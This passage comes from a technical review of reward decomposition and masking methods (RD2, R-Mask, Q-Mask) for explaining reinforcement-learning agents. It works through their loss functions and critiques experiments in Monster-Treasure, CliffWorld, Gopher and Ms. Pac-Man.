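3. The logarithm of a weight near 0 is a huge negative number, so a network could reduce this sum without limit by closing one weight and leaving all the others open. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with an upper bound that avoids the problem:

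   Σ_l log m_{c,l}(s) ≤ log Σ_l m_{c,l}(s)

4. They treat H(ψ(s)) as independent of the mask and drop it. What remains is the logarithm of the mask's size, M_c = Σ_l m_{c,l}(s), added up over the channels.

RD2 minimises Σ_c log M_c. Lu and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which is the size itself, so that up to the relative weight of the two terms the loss is

L_sparse = Σ_c (log M_c + M_c)

The logarithm's gradient with respect to each weight is 1/M_c, where M_c is the sum of the weights. This gradient is 0.1 when the sum is 10 but only 0.001 when it is 1,000. The L1 penalty's gradient stays the same whatever the sum, so it also works on wide masks.

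The second step is the weakest because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres lowers its entropy by about 10 bits, although no information is lost. For a fixed mask, a rule about one constant can cover a separate weight for each feature, since the logarithms add up, though a reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper doubted this.

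Geiger and Kubin's own formula corrects for this. With h for the entropy of a continuous variable,

H(X | Y) = h(X) − h(Y) + E[log |det J|]

where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output changes with the input. For a fixed mask without zeros, h(Y) is h(X) + Σ_l log m_l and the last term is also Σ_l log m_l, so everything cancels and the information loss is 0. The next network can recover the features by dividing by the weights. If a weight is exactly 0, another of their theorems makes the loss infinite, as long as the other features don't determine the missing one. It is infinite whether the mask removes one such feature or a thousand.

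For a fixed mask over continuous features, the information loss is thus either zero or infinite, so a network can't learn from it. Mask size is a practical substitute for information loss but doesn't estimate it. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) defines a relative measure for systems whose information loss is infinite and relates it to the number of dimensions a variable has. Such a measure could distinguish removing ten features from removing a thousand, but it would still not account for scaling.

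Small weights would limit information if the method added noise after masking. If the feature and the noise are independent and each follows a bell curve with variance 1, the noisy masked feature carries 0.5 bits about the original at a weight of 1, 0.16 bits at 0.5, and only 0.007 bits at 0.1. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses noise in this way to explain image classifiers. Its method gives, in bits, how much information each region of an image provides. It also guarantees that the network's decision doesn't need the regions that score close to zero, which a mask without noise can't guarantee.

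### Keeping the channels apart

For orthogonality, Lu and colleagues minimise the mutual information between each pair of sub-states. They estimate it from its parts:

I(s_c; s_d) = H(s_c) − H(s_c | s_d)

They again take the entropy approximations from Lin and colleagues. The first part becomes log M_c, and the second becomes

H(s_c | s_d) ≈ log Σ_l max(0, m_{c,l} − m_{d,l})

A feature contributes to this sum only to the extent that channel c keeps it and channel d doesn't. Another reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper objected that the only support for this formula is an analogy with the sparseness loss.

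Monster-Treasure shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose each channel's mask starts with weight 1 for the coordinates in its ideal sub-state and 0 for the others. The table shows the effect of changing only the treasure mask's weight for the agent's two coordinates. The estimates use base-2 logarithms, and the true values again assume that each position carries 4 bits.

| Weight for the agent's coordinates | Estimated entropy of the treasure sub-state | Estimated shared information | True shared information | Can the channel predict its reward? |
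|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 bits | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 4 bits | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | No |

With a weight of 0.1, both losses are almost as low as if the mask had dropped the agent, but the sub-state still contains the agent's exact position, which the network can recover by multiplying by ten. So training can appear to satisfy both orthogonality and sufficiency even when no mask over the coordinates could actually do so. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern in their own masks, where both channels kept the agent's coordinates but one gave them much larger weights. They attribute the difference to the loss that separates the channels, and argue that a channel still requires any coordinate whose weight isn't zero. By that standard, a mask's brightness at some spot doesn't measure how much the spot matters.

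In one version of RD2, Lin and colleagues maximise H(s_c | s_d) alone rather than minimising mutual information. This rewards a channel for keeping features that the other one drops. Lu and colleagues' formula also contains H(s_c), so it pushes every mask to shrink a second time.

The other version of RD2 doesn't use mask size to separate the channels. It maximises H(r_c | s_d, a), which, as explained earlier, is closer to the verbal requirement of orthogonality. Lin and colleagues assume that this entropy grows with the logarithm of the reward's variance, as it does for a bell curve. They then train an extra network to predict channel c's reward from channel d's sub-state, and use its squared error as an estimate of the variance. The extra network tries to reduce the error while the mask for channel d tries to increase it:

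L_div = −Σ_{c≠d} log min (r̂_c(s_c, a) − r̂_cd(s_d, a))²

where r̂_cd is the extra network's prediction and the minimum is over that network's weights. Making a feature smaller doesn't help the mask here, because the extra network can scale it up again. But this version needs an extra network for every ordered pair of channels, which means 2 networks for two channels and 90 for ten.

### R-Mask, Q-Mask and RD2 step by step

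All three methods need a designer to set the number of channels. They differ in the following ways.

| | RD2 | R-Mask | Q-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards known in training | Total only | Total only | Each channel's |
| Reward networks see | Sub-states | Sub-states | (has none) |
| Value networks see | Full state | Full state | Sub-states |
| Sparseness loss | log M_c | log M_c + M_c | log M_c + M_c |
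| Loss that separates channels | H(s_c \| s_d) or H(r_c \| s_d, a) | I(s_c; s_d) | I(s_c; s_d) |
| Intervention on named features | No | Yes | Yes |

R-Mask is therefore RD2 with an intervention, an L1 penalty and a different separation loss. While an R-Mask agent plays, it occasionally moves at random but otherwise picks the action with the highest sum of component values, and it stores what happened. After a warm-up period, the program also makes four kinds of update, each on a fresh random batch of stored moves. The intervals are for the Atari games.

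1. Every 20 steps, it trains the encoder on the invariance loss, the reward networks on L_sum and the masks on L_sparse.
2. Every 100 steps, it trains the masks to share less information.
3. Every 20 steps, it trains the value networks together on the total reward, to reduce the error

   δ = r + γ Σ_c Q′_c(s′, a*) − Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

4. Every 20 steps, it trains each value network on its own predicted reward, to reduce the error

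   δ_c = r̂_c + γQ′_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a)

As in drDQN, Q′ is an older copy of the network. The third update lets the agent learn to play before the reward networks have learned to split the reward sensibly, and the fourth divides the value among the channels. If the predicted rewards don't add up to the real reward, these two updates move the values toward different targets.

Q-Mask has no reward networks and skips the third update. In the fourth, it uses each channel's true reward and computes the values from sub-states. Lu and colleagues didn't try to learn the reward split and masked values at the same time, because they expected that poor masks would make it hard to learn a good policy, and that a poor policy would in turn collect uninformative data for learning the masks.

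Taken literally, Lu and colleagues' pseudo-code trains the masks only to be small and to share little information, which would not stop a mask from blocking out the whole state. The masks must therefore also learn from the errors in predicting rewards or values. For Q-Mask, the text does describe the masks as learning together with the agent's main objective.

To test the two information losses, sparseness and orthogonality, Lu and colleagues also train "Lite" versions of R-Mask and Q-Mask without them. A mask that keeps the whole state satisfies all the remaining losses, so a Lite mask removes parts of the state only where this happens to help the predictions. The Lite versions drop both losses at once, so comparing them with the full versions in the Atari games can't show which loss caused the difference.

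### What the masks can explain

R-Mask's value networks take the full state as input, so its masks show which features are enough to predict a reward, not which features the policy used. Lu and colleagues interpret the masks as showing the agent's attention, but that interpretation needs separate evidence that the value networks rely on the features the masks select.

R-Mask's masks also concern only the next reward. One reviewer called Lin and colleagues' framework "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how the environment changes, and R-Mask has the same limitation. A hole three moves away in Gopher, like the location of the uncollected key, can determine the agent's choice without affecting the next reward. This limitation matters most in the states people are likely to ask about, where the agent is preparing for something.

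Q-Mask's masks are better suited to explaining choices, because they limit what the agent can use when it computes its long-term values.

Even that limit is incomplete when the mask depends on the state. The mask network reads the whole image, so the pattern of open and closed weights can carry information about parts that the mask hides. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks the important features of an input and a predictor that sees only those features. When they trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one pixel, the predictor still identified 96 percent of the digits. A single pixel's value can't show which digit an image contains, so the selector must have recognised the digit itself and encoded it in its choice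 of pixel.

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution under such a training objective. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises larger selections, then the optimal selector keeps at most one feature. They proved a similar result for features that only decide which other features matter. In their example, the sign of one number determines whether the first eight or the last seven of ten other numbers produce the outcome. The selector picks the right group, and that choice is enough for the predictor to apply the right rule, so the explanation never includes the number whose sign determined the group.

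R-Mask and Q-Mask also penalise large masks and train the mask network together with the network that uses its output, so they could learn the same trick. However, their masks have continuous weights, while the theorems cover selections that keep or drop each feature. The size of a mask does not measure how much information gets through. On RD2's grid of 11 by 11 cells, a mask that keeps one cell covers less than 1 percent of the grid, but the choice of cell can carry log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits, which is enough to distinguish every combination of rewards in Gopher.

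In the game with the locked chest, the mask could reveal the chest only when the agent holds the key. The reward network would then predict 10 points whenever the chest is visible. The mask would never show the key, so the explanation would miss the cause that the reward channels had already left out. This mask would look sensible to a person, whereas a code like the one in the digit experiment would probably look strange.

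Jethani and colleagues also propose a test, EVAL-X. They toss a coin for each input feature to decide whether to remove it, and train a separate predictor on the resulting inputs. These random selections contain no code, so the predictor has to learn from the features themselves. If it does badly on the features the selector chose, the original predictor was probably relying on which features were selected. One could test R-Mask similarly by training a new reward network on randomly masked states. Retraining a network on R-Mask's own sub-states wouldn't be enough, because the new network could learn the code too.

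Intervening on non-causal factors closes neither gap, because it covers only the factors someone has specified. In Gopher, the score display is the only one specified, so every loss can still be low when a mask highlights a bird that always flies over the gopher.

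## Experiments in small worlds where the right explanation is known

A mask can have a low training loss and still be wrong, so checking it requires a correct explanation to compare it with. In a small world, researchers can compute that explanation or work it out from the rules. Juozapaitis et al. did this for component values in a grid world called CliffWorld, and Lin et al. and Lu et al. did it for masks in Monster-Treasure. The correct values in CliffWorld are the rewards that the agent's own policy earns. The correct masks in Monster-Treasure contain the coordinates that each reward depends on, whether or not the agent uses them, so they describe the game rather than the agent.

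### Exact component values in CliffWorld

CliffWorld contains cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasure chests, with one reward channel for each kind of object. The agent loses 10 points for entering a cliff cell and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for one chest and 15 for the other. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the monster's penalty as −20 in their text and −2 in a caption. Either value would work for the comparison, as long as the training and the exact calculation used the same one. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a chest ends the episode, but collecting gold does not. The best policy goes around and along a range of cliffs to the chest worth 15.

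At each point in training, the team took the policy π that picks the action with the highest total and worked out what it would really earn. Because they knew the rules of the game, they could apply

Q_c(s, a) ← R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′))

to every cell and move until the values settled. The error is the average absolute difference between these values and the agent's own. An agent that plays badly can still have an error of zero if it correctly forecasts its bad results, so the error measures the accuracy of explanations separately from skill.

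The errors fell nearly to zero for drDQN and the network version of drSARSA, but not for HRA. HRA failed to learn the game, while the other two learned the best policy. The learning curves average five runs, with ten test games at each point. A version of the game in which the agent did not always move as it chose gave similar results.

This is a limited test of neural networks, because each channel's network was equivalent to a table with a separate number for each cell and move. The network was linear, and its input was a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell. The convergence theorem for drQ covers tables, so the result mainly confirms that the theorem's prediction still holds with a standard optimiser and limited training.

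The low error of drSARSA's version is harder to explain. Its values include the effects of random moves, and the agent still made one move in ten at random late in training. Beside a cliff, a quarter of those random moves take the agent over the edge, where it loses 10 points and the chance of earning 15. This lowers the expected return by about 0.6 for each step along the cliffs, and the loss should appear in the agent's values but not in the exact ones. Averaging may have hidden the difference, since it affects only some cells and channels. An explanation of a move at the cliff's edge could then have a larger error than the average.

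HRA's mistake is easiest to see in the cell directly below the treasure. Moving up would collect the treasure, but HRA moves right, into a wall, and stays there until the episode runs out. Its treasure values for the two moves are nearly the same, because after hitting the wall it could still go up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the treasure's value by only 1 percent, or 0.15 for the full chest. HRA also predicts future gold for every move except up, which ends the episode. Even 400 moves away, a gold bar worth 10 adds more than 0.15 to a move's value.

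The gold value is calculated as if the agent will leave to fetch the gold, and the treasure value as if it will go up on the next move. The agent does neither, so the correct value for moving right is 0 in both channels. A single action value would show only that the agent preferred the wall, while the unexpected gold entry shows why.

The agent's position is the only input in CliffWorld, so the experiment can't test whether an explanation identifies the right features. Monster-Treasure has six inputs and is better suited for this test.

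### Recovering two rewards from their total

Lin and colleagues gave RD2 the six coordinates, the action and the total reward. It had to learn two reward channels and, for each, a mask made of six fixed weights. Over training, the prediction errors in both channels fell close to zero. One mask ended up keeping the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the other those of the agent and the monster.

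The strongest evidence comes from moves that land the agent on the treasure and the wandering monster at once. The total reward is then 0, the same as for an empty cell, but RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster (the true values are 2 and −2). For a move that earned neither reward, it predicted 0.11 and −0.15.

The right masks make this possible. Landing on the treasure alone earns 2. The monster channel's mask hides the treasure, so that channel can't supply those 2 points without also predicting them for moves that earn nothing. The treasure channel has to supply them, and since its mask hides the monster, it predicts the same 2 points when the monster is there too. So if the masks and the total are right, the separate rewards must also be right, apart from a shift between the channels that depends on the agent's position and move, like the +5 and −5 in the earlier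 example. The reverse isn't true, as R-Mask's results show.

### Ten runs of Q-Mask and R-Mask

Lu and colleagues ran both of their methods ten times on the version in which the monster stays put. They scored the masks by how far they deviated from the ideal ones and counted a score below 1 as effective.

| | Rewards known in training | Mean mask error | Standard deviation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
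| Q-Mask | Each channel's | 0.507 | 0.302 | 1.97 |
| R-Mask | Total only | 1.913 | 1.133 | 2 |

The gap between the mask errors is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But R-Mask's runs varied widely. If their scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one run in five would have scored below 1. In a typical fault, R-Mask's treasure mask gave some weight to the monster's coordinates.

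Q-Mask's return falls 0.03 short of the maximum of 2, a gap that would result if the agent hit the monster instead of reaching the treasure about once in 130 episodes. Lu and colleagues suggest that, early in training, half-learned masks hide coordinates the agent needs. The ideal masks may also contribute, because they hide the monster from the treasure channel even when it affects how much treasure the agent will collect.

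For the same reason, good masks and a good return don't show that Q-Mask's component values are right. In the earlier calculation with ideal masks, one component value was 1.50 instead of 0. Lu and colleagues present component values for one state, where moving right has the highest total and moving left the lowest. This world has only 3,360 states, so an exact calculation like the one for CliffWorld would be easy, and it would show how much masking distorts the RDX.

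### Why RD2 succeeded where R-Mask failed

RD2 and R-Mask both learn from the total reward and predict it from masked states, but only RD2 is reported to have found the right masks.

Some of the conflict may come from how the two teams report their results. Lin and colleagues don't say how many runs their curves for this game represent, and R-Mask probably succeeded in some runs too. The teams also judge masks differently. Lin and colleagues accept a much lower weight for the agent's coordinates in one of RD2's masks than in the other, while Lu and colleagues measure how far each weight is from its ideal value of 0 or 1. If their score is the sum of the absolute errors of all twelve weights, two weights of 0.1 where the ideal is 1 would add 1.8, almost as much as R-Mask's average score. Still, R-Mask's weight on the monster's coordinates in the treasure mask is wrong by either standard.

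The losses also differ. As before, M_c is the total weight in channel c's mask. Let D_c be the weight that channel c keeps beyond what the other channel keeps, Σ_l max(0, m_{c,l} − m_{d,l}). If b and g are the strengths of the sparseness and separation losses, each channel contributes the following:

- RD2: b log M_c − g log D_c
- R-Mask: b(log M_c + M_c) + g(log M_c − log D_c)

Suppose training cuts every weight to a tenth of its value. The base-2 logs of M_c and D_c then both fall by 3.32, and RD2's loss changes by 3.32(g − b). The loss therefore rises if the separation term's strength, g, is greater than the sparseness term's strength, b, and the masks stay open. In R-Mask, the two changes in the separation term cancel and the sparseness term falls, so the total loss always falls. R-Mask's weights can therefore keep shrinking while its reward networks scale the inputs back up.

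This can't be the full explanation, because Q-Mask uses the same two mask losses and did well. Stronger shrinkage should also help remove the monster from the treasure mask. These losses may be adequate when each channel has its own reward to predict, but too weak to separate the channels when only the total reward is known. One could test this by giving R-Mask the separation loss of RD2, which neither team did.

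The settings may matter as well. Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for the reward, value and mask networks, and the same rate for Atari games, whereas Lin and colleagues gave each loss its own coefficient. One NeurIPS reviewer found it unclear how sensitive RD2 was to its settings and starting conditions (published reviews, *RD²*, 2020).

Both methods receive the same coordinates, but they may use different kinds of mask. RD2 had to learn only twelve fixed numbers. Lu and colleagues define a mask as the output of a network that takes the state as input, and if they kept that design here, R-Mask had a harder function to learn. The invariance loss is unlikely to be the cause, since every coordinate in this game matters to at least one reward and there is no score display to remove.

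The training data differ too. Even a careful agent may collide with a wandering monster, which it meets in many places, whereas it can easily avoid one that stays put. R-Mask's agent reached the maximum return, so by then it was hitting the monster only on random trial moves, if at all. The monster channel needs collisions to learn the penalty. In the one state for which Lu and colleagues list R-Mask's predictions, the total was off by 0.10 for the step into the monster and by less than 0.02 for the other three moves. This is consistent with a shortage of collisions, but one state is weak evidence. A shortage also wouldn't by itself explain why the treasure mask kept the monster.

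The cause is unknown. Finding it would require running both methods on the same version of the game and changing one difference at a time. For now, although R-Mask's result shows that the total reward often isn't enough to find the right masks, RD2's shows that it can be.

### Accurate rewards from inaccurate masks

R-Mask predicted rewards well despite its masks. The table gives the treasure channel's prediction first in each pair, then the monster channel's.

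| The agent steps onto | True rewards | RD2 | R-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasure | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | 2.29, −0.29 |
| The monster | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | 0.29, −2.19 |
| An empty cell | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | 0.31, −0.30 |

Subtracting one move's predicted reward from another's mostly cancels the steady error of about 0.3 in R-Mask's channels. Stepping onto the treasure should earn 2 more in the treasure channel than stepping onto an empty cell. R-Mask predicts a difference of 1.98, and RD2 predicts 1.74. For the monster, the difference should be −2, and R-Mask predicts −1.89 while RD2 predicts −1.71. R-Mask's differences are more accurate in these few examples, even though its masks are worse.

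This is possible because a network's output need not depend on every input that its mask lets through. R-Mask's treasure prediction was 0.29 for the step onto the monster and 0.28 and 0.31 for the two steps onto empty cells. The treasure network's output thus seems to have depended little on the monster's position here, although the mask included it. The networks could have predicted the rewards equally well with a mask that kept all six coordinates.

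Accurate prediction is therefore evidence that a mask has kept everything its channel needs, but the mask may also include coordinates that don't matter. These could mislead a user into thinking that the monster's position affected the expected treasure. Lu and colleagues take R-Mask's accurate rewards as a sign that its decision is trustworthy, which is reasonable for the rewards but not for the masks. They also cite accurate rewards as a reason for confidence in the masks in Gopher, where they have no ideal mask for comparison. A more direct check would be to move the monster and see whether the treasure prediction changes.

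The agent's return is no better as a check on the masks, because R-Mask's value networks see the full state and the agent can play perfectly even if its masks are wrong.

### What six named coordinates leave out

A channel's mask can keep any subset of Monster-Treasure's six coordinates, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible masks. For the 11-by-11 grid of image features that RD2 uses in Atari games, there are 2¹²¹, or about 3 × 10³⁶, and the right mask changes as objects move. The six coordinates are also named, so anyone can tell what a mask has kept. An image has no named coordinates, so a network must first learn features, which may mix several objects. Success in Monster-Treasure is little evidence of how well a method handles that step. In Gopher, Lu and colleagues judged R-Mask's masks to be better than Q-Mask's, the reverse of their ranking in Monster-Treasure.

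Two channels are also an easy case. R-Mask's channels have no names, so Lu and colleagues looked at the masks and decided by hand which one belonged to the treasure. Two masks can be matched to two rewards in only two ways, but with five of each there are 120. Someone also has to choose the number of channels, and in the published NeurIPS reviews another reviewer asked whether RD2 would leave a surplus channel empty.

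Lin and colleagues' definition doesn't allow one channel's sub-state to lie inside another's, so no channel can have an empty sub-state, which would lie inside all the others. A third channel in Monster-Treasure would need at least one coordinate of the monster and at least one of the treasure, because otherwise its sub-state would lie inside one of the other two channels'. It would have to predict some invented reward that depends on both objects, and the other two channels would have to cancel that reward out.

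Monster-Treasure is also an easy test of causal claims, because the program places the objects at random, so the coordinates that predict a reward are also the ones that cause it. A method that can't distinguish prediction from causation could still find the ideal masks. Neither team tested its method on a version that would expose this failure, such as one where the monster and the treasure are always on opposite sides of the agent.

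## Experiments on Atari games

The state in an Atari game is an image, and no ground-truth masks are available for comparison. Lu and colleagues therefore evaluated their masks partly with metrics that don't require ground truth and partly by viewing them alongside the game.

### Two games and the states worth explaining

The farmer in Gopher earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, so the game has two reward channels. Ms. Pac-Man has three channels, which give 0.25 for eating a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost. The player can eat ghosts, up to four in all, only after an energy pill has turned them blue. Neither game has a negative reward, so losing a life has no channel of its own and shows up only as a drop in the rewards the agent expects to collect.

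The agents repeated each action four times, and their discount factor was 0.95, at which a reward 14 moves away counts for about half.

Many moves in such games hardly matter, so Lu and colleagues looked for "critical" states, in which the highest action value exceeds the second highest by 10 or 15 percent (they give both figures). They also looked at states in which the agent earned a reward. Choosing critical states avoids near-ties, where small errors can change the explanation. But the percentage also depends on how much reward the agent expects regardless of its choice. For example, values of 1.0 and 0.8 differ by 25 percent. If both actions also lead to another 5 points later, the values become 6.0 and 5.8, which differ by 3 percent. The state then no longer qualifies, although the difference between the actions is still 0.2 points.

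### The scoreboard

The first comparison, in Gopher, used no masks. Lu and colleagues trained one agent with plain reward decomposition and another that also learned to predict each channel's next reward from the full screen. The plain agent scored 15.62 and the other 14.43, a drop of 7.62 percent, which they consider moderate. The plain agent's score has a margin of ±1.58, wider than the drop of 1.19, so the extra task may not have lowered the score.

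They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses an output's gradients to weight the network's feature maps. In the state they show, the farmer has filled a hole and earned a reward of 0.15. The map for the ground channel's long-term value highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for its predicted reward highlighted a relevant but imprecise area, the farmer's body and the leftmost ground.

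The score goes up because the agent has earned a reward, so the first map shows an effect of the reward in place of its cause. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way a long-term value blends near and distant rewards, and conclude that maps of predicted rewards show more about what the agent is currently doing.

Another possible reason is that the network uses the displayed score to predict the value, which is a forecast of future rewards. The score records only past rewards, but if the game gets harder as the score rises, the digits help to predict what the agent will earn, even though repainting them would change nothing in the game. The map would then be right about the network and wrong only about the game, which would make it useful for checking whether the agent has learned a bad habit. A single map isn't enough to tell whether this happened or Grad-CAM was misleading.

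A third agent learned to predict rewards from the total alone, which is all that R-Mask receives. It scored 13.78. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted a passing bird or had no clear focus, whereas R-Mask's masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher. Lu and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that an agent needs their extra losses to connect parts of the screen with the right rewards. But a mask shows which parts of the screen a network received, while a Grad-CAM map shows which parts its output responded to. A fair comparison would have used Grad-CAM maps of R-Mask's own reward networks.

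### Fidelity and the size of the masks

The main results compare R-Mask and Q-Mask with their Lite versions, which lack the sparseness and orthogonality losses. "Mask size" is the average weight in a mask; Lu and colleagues call this average sparsity.

| Game and method | Fidelity | Mask size | Orthogonality score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 ± 2.58 |
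| Gopher, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 ± 3.06 |
| Gopher, R-Mask | 84.58% | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 ± 2.04 |
| Gopher, R-Mask Lite | 79.92% | 0.488 | 2.8 | 12.48 ± 0.83 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask | – | 0.00034 | 27.42 | 19.75 ± 0.11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 ± 0.16 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 65.75% | 0.435 | −8.449 | 27.86 ± 0.59 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask Lite | 88.16% | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 ± 0.16 |

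Fidelity is the share of decisions that stay the same when the value networks see only the sub-states. As Lu and colleagues point out, fidelity is 100 percent if every mask weight is 1, because each sub-state is then identical to the full state. High fidelity is therefore informative only if the masks are small. Q-Mask has no fidelity score, presumably because its agent never chooses from the full state.

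In Gopher, R-Mask produced masks less than a quarter the size of those from its Lite version, and its choices changed less often. This is the best quantitative evidence for the method in the Atari experiments, since a trade-off between size and fidelity can't explain both improvements.

The result in Ms. Pac-Man is less favourable. The Lite version's 88 percent means little, because its masks kept 93 percent of the total weight. R-Mask's masks kept less than half as much, and about one decision in three changed. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the game's many moving characters and its third channel. The masks' short horizon is probably another reason, since R-Mask learns them by predicting the next reward, while a player in a maze often heads for something many moves away.

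Fidelity also has weaknesses that affect both games. Switching to an equally good action lowers the score as much as a fatal mistake does. This could matter in Ms. Pac-Man, where "down" and "down-right" may do the same thing in a vertical corridor. Saulières describes a method by Yang and colleagues that compares the rewards the policy earns from the original and masked states, so harmless changes don't lower the score. R-Mask's value networks were also not trained on masked states, so some choices may change just because the input is unfamiliar.

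A small mask can also get a high fidelity without selecting anything. If all the weights were 0.1, every action value in a typical network without constant terms would shrink to a tenth and the ranking would stay the same. The mask size would be 0.1 and the fidelity 100 percent. The masks that Lu and colleagues show are not uniform, but the averages in the table can't rule out that part of R-Mask's result arises this way. A useful control would be to shuffle each mask's weights across the screen and measure fidelity again.

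### Q-Mask's nearly empty masks

Q-Mask's masks for Ms. Pac-Man had an average weight of 0.00034. If they had blocked the rest of the input, the agent would have seen almost nothing, but it still earned 19.75, about two thirds of what its Lite version earned. The value networks may have amplified the tiny weights, which the loss allows, the agent may have learned to play partly without visual input, or the masks may have opened only in a few states. In any of these cases, the sparseness loss appears to have outweighed the need to play well.

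In Gopher, the same losses had the opposite effect. Q-Mask's masks were larger than those of its Lite version (0.782 against 0.468), although the full version has an extra penalty on size. Lu and colleagues still prefer the full version's masks because, in their example, one mask picks out the farmer's encounter with the gopher and the other leaves out the sky. Even if they are right about this example, it may not be typical.

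Masking the input doesn't have to reduce performance this much. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Atari agents on screens masked according to what mattered for human players' decisions. On average, these agents scored slightly higher than agents trained on full screens, though the difference was not significant. Agents trained with the inverted masks did worse in most games and learned almost nothing in Seaquest. This control shows that the agents needed the parts of the screen that the original masks kept. Lu and colleagues have no such control for Q-Mask.

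It is hard to tell how much the masks reduce the agents' skill, even from the figures Lu and colleagues give. They also report scores after 10 million steps, in different units, and those scores rank the methods differently.

| | Plain decomposition | R-Mask | Q-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, score in the first set of results | 15.62 | 14.54 | 13.56 |
| Gopher, after 10 million steps | 7,881 | 8,671 | 8,079 |
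| Ms. Pac-Man, after 10 million steps | 5,810 | 6,962 | 5,818 |

Plain decomposition ranks first on one measure and last on the other. Lu and colleagues call the later figures a rough comparison because some methods ran under different conditions. The agents learned to play the games. Lu and colleagues quote average human scores of 2,413 for Gopher and 6,952 for Ms. Pac-Man.

### One choice in Gopher, worked through

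For one critical state in Gopher, Lu and colleagues give R-Mask's component values for moving left and for moving left while striking.

| | Gopher channel | Ground channel | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| LEFT minus LEFTFIRE | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The last row is the RDX, the list of differences by channel. Moving left is better because of the gopher and slightly worse for the ground. (In two places Lu and colleagues write that the agent prefers LEFTFIRE, but the values show the reverse.)

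They stop at the RDX, but the MSX, the shortest sufficient list of reasons, can be computed from it. The total disadvantage d is 0.047. The gopher's +0.396 exceeds d, so MSX⁺ is {0.396}. Removing its only member leaves a just-insufficient advantage v of 0. The ground's 0.047 exceeds v, so MSX⁻ is {0.047}. The MSX is therefore the same as the RDX, as it is in every two-channel game when the channels disagree. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has three channels, the MSX can leave out at most one entry when there is a trade-off.

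The gopher entry is large enough to take seriously, but the ground entry may be an error. In the next state, the farmer earned both rewards at once, 0.8 for the gopher and 0.15 for the ground. R-Mask predicted 0.827 and 0.199. Its ground prediction was off by 0.049, slightly more than the whole ground entry in the RDX. An error in one reward isn't the same as an error in a difference between values, but the agent learns the component values from these predictions.

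The RDX also can't show what the agent expects to happen with the gopher. A value of 0.486 for LEFTFIRE could mean that a hit is certain about ten moves later, since 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.48. It could also mean that there is a 64 percent chance of a hit on the next move and no chance of one afterwards.

One of R-Mask's masks covers the farmer and the gopher, and the other covers the ground. Both shrink as the farmer gets closer. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a plan in which the farmer first runs left, then strikes upward when the gopher emerges, to collect both rewards. The agent may well have been following this plan, but the evidence for it comes from the component values and the next frames, since a mask contains no action or order of events.

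The mask adds a location. With a single gopher on the screen, a viewer already knows where to look from the name of the channel. The location would help more if there were several holes or ghosts, because the RDX can't show which of them the agent is targeting.

Even then, R-Mask's masks explain only a small part of the values. The ground value is 0.683. Filling a hole earns a reward of 0.15, so doing it on the next move would contribute 0.15 × 0.95, or 0.14. About four fifths of the value must therefore come from other moves or from errors. The mask was trained on the next reward, so it gives no information about the rest.

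Q-Mask's masks could in principle cover the rest. In Lu and colleagues' example, the farmer moves right instead of striking at once, and the masks shrink towards the bottom right of the screen. They again infer that the agent plans to move first and strike afterwards. However, they find Q-Mask's masks in Gopher less distinct than R-Mask's, and suggest that learning from long-term values may lead the agent to associate its rewards with the displayed score. If they are right, the invariance loss failed to make the encoder ignore the score, which is what they designed it to do.

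### Chasing or fleeing in Ms. Pac-Man

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the player stands at a crossroads near a ghost and moves down instead of down-right. R-Mask's first mask covers the player and the ghost. Lu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations of the move in the same caption, writing first that the player evades the ghost by going down, and then that going down causes a collision and earns a reward.

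The player was chasing the ghost. The paper elsewhere describes the ghost as blue and underneath the player, and the next state gave a reward of 5, the reward for eating a ghost. The mask could not have shown whether the player was chasing the ghost or fleeing it, because the ghost matters to the choice in either case.

The component values could better distinguish chasing a ghost from fleeing one. If the player is chasing, the advantage of moving down should lie mostly in the ghost channel. If the player is fleeing, the advantage should be spread over all three channels, because losing a life ends the chance to collect dots, pills and ghosts. Explaining this move therefore depends more on the reward decomposition than on the mask, and a separate channel for losing a life would make the difference clearer.

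The size of the mask is no better as evidence. In Ms. Pac-Man, the mask grew as the player and the ghost approached each other, while in Gopher, the masks shrank as the farmer approached. Lu and colleagues interpret both changes as signs that the mask follows the action, but almost any change would support that interpretation unless one knows in advance which change to expect.

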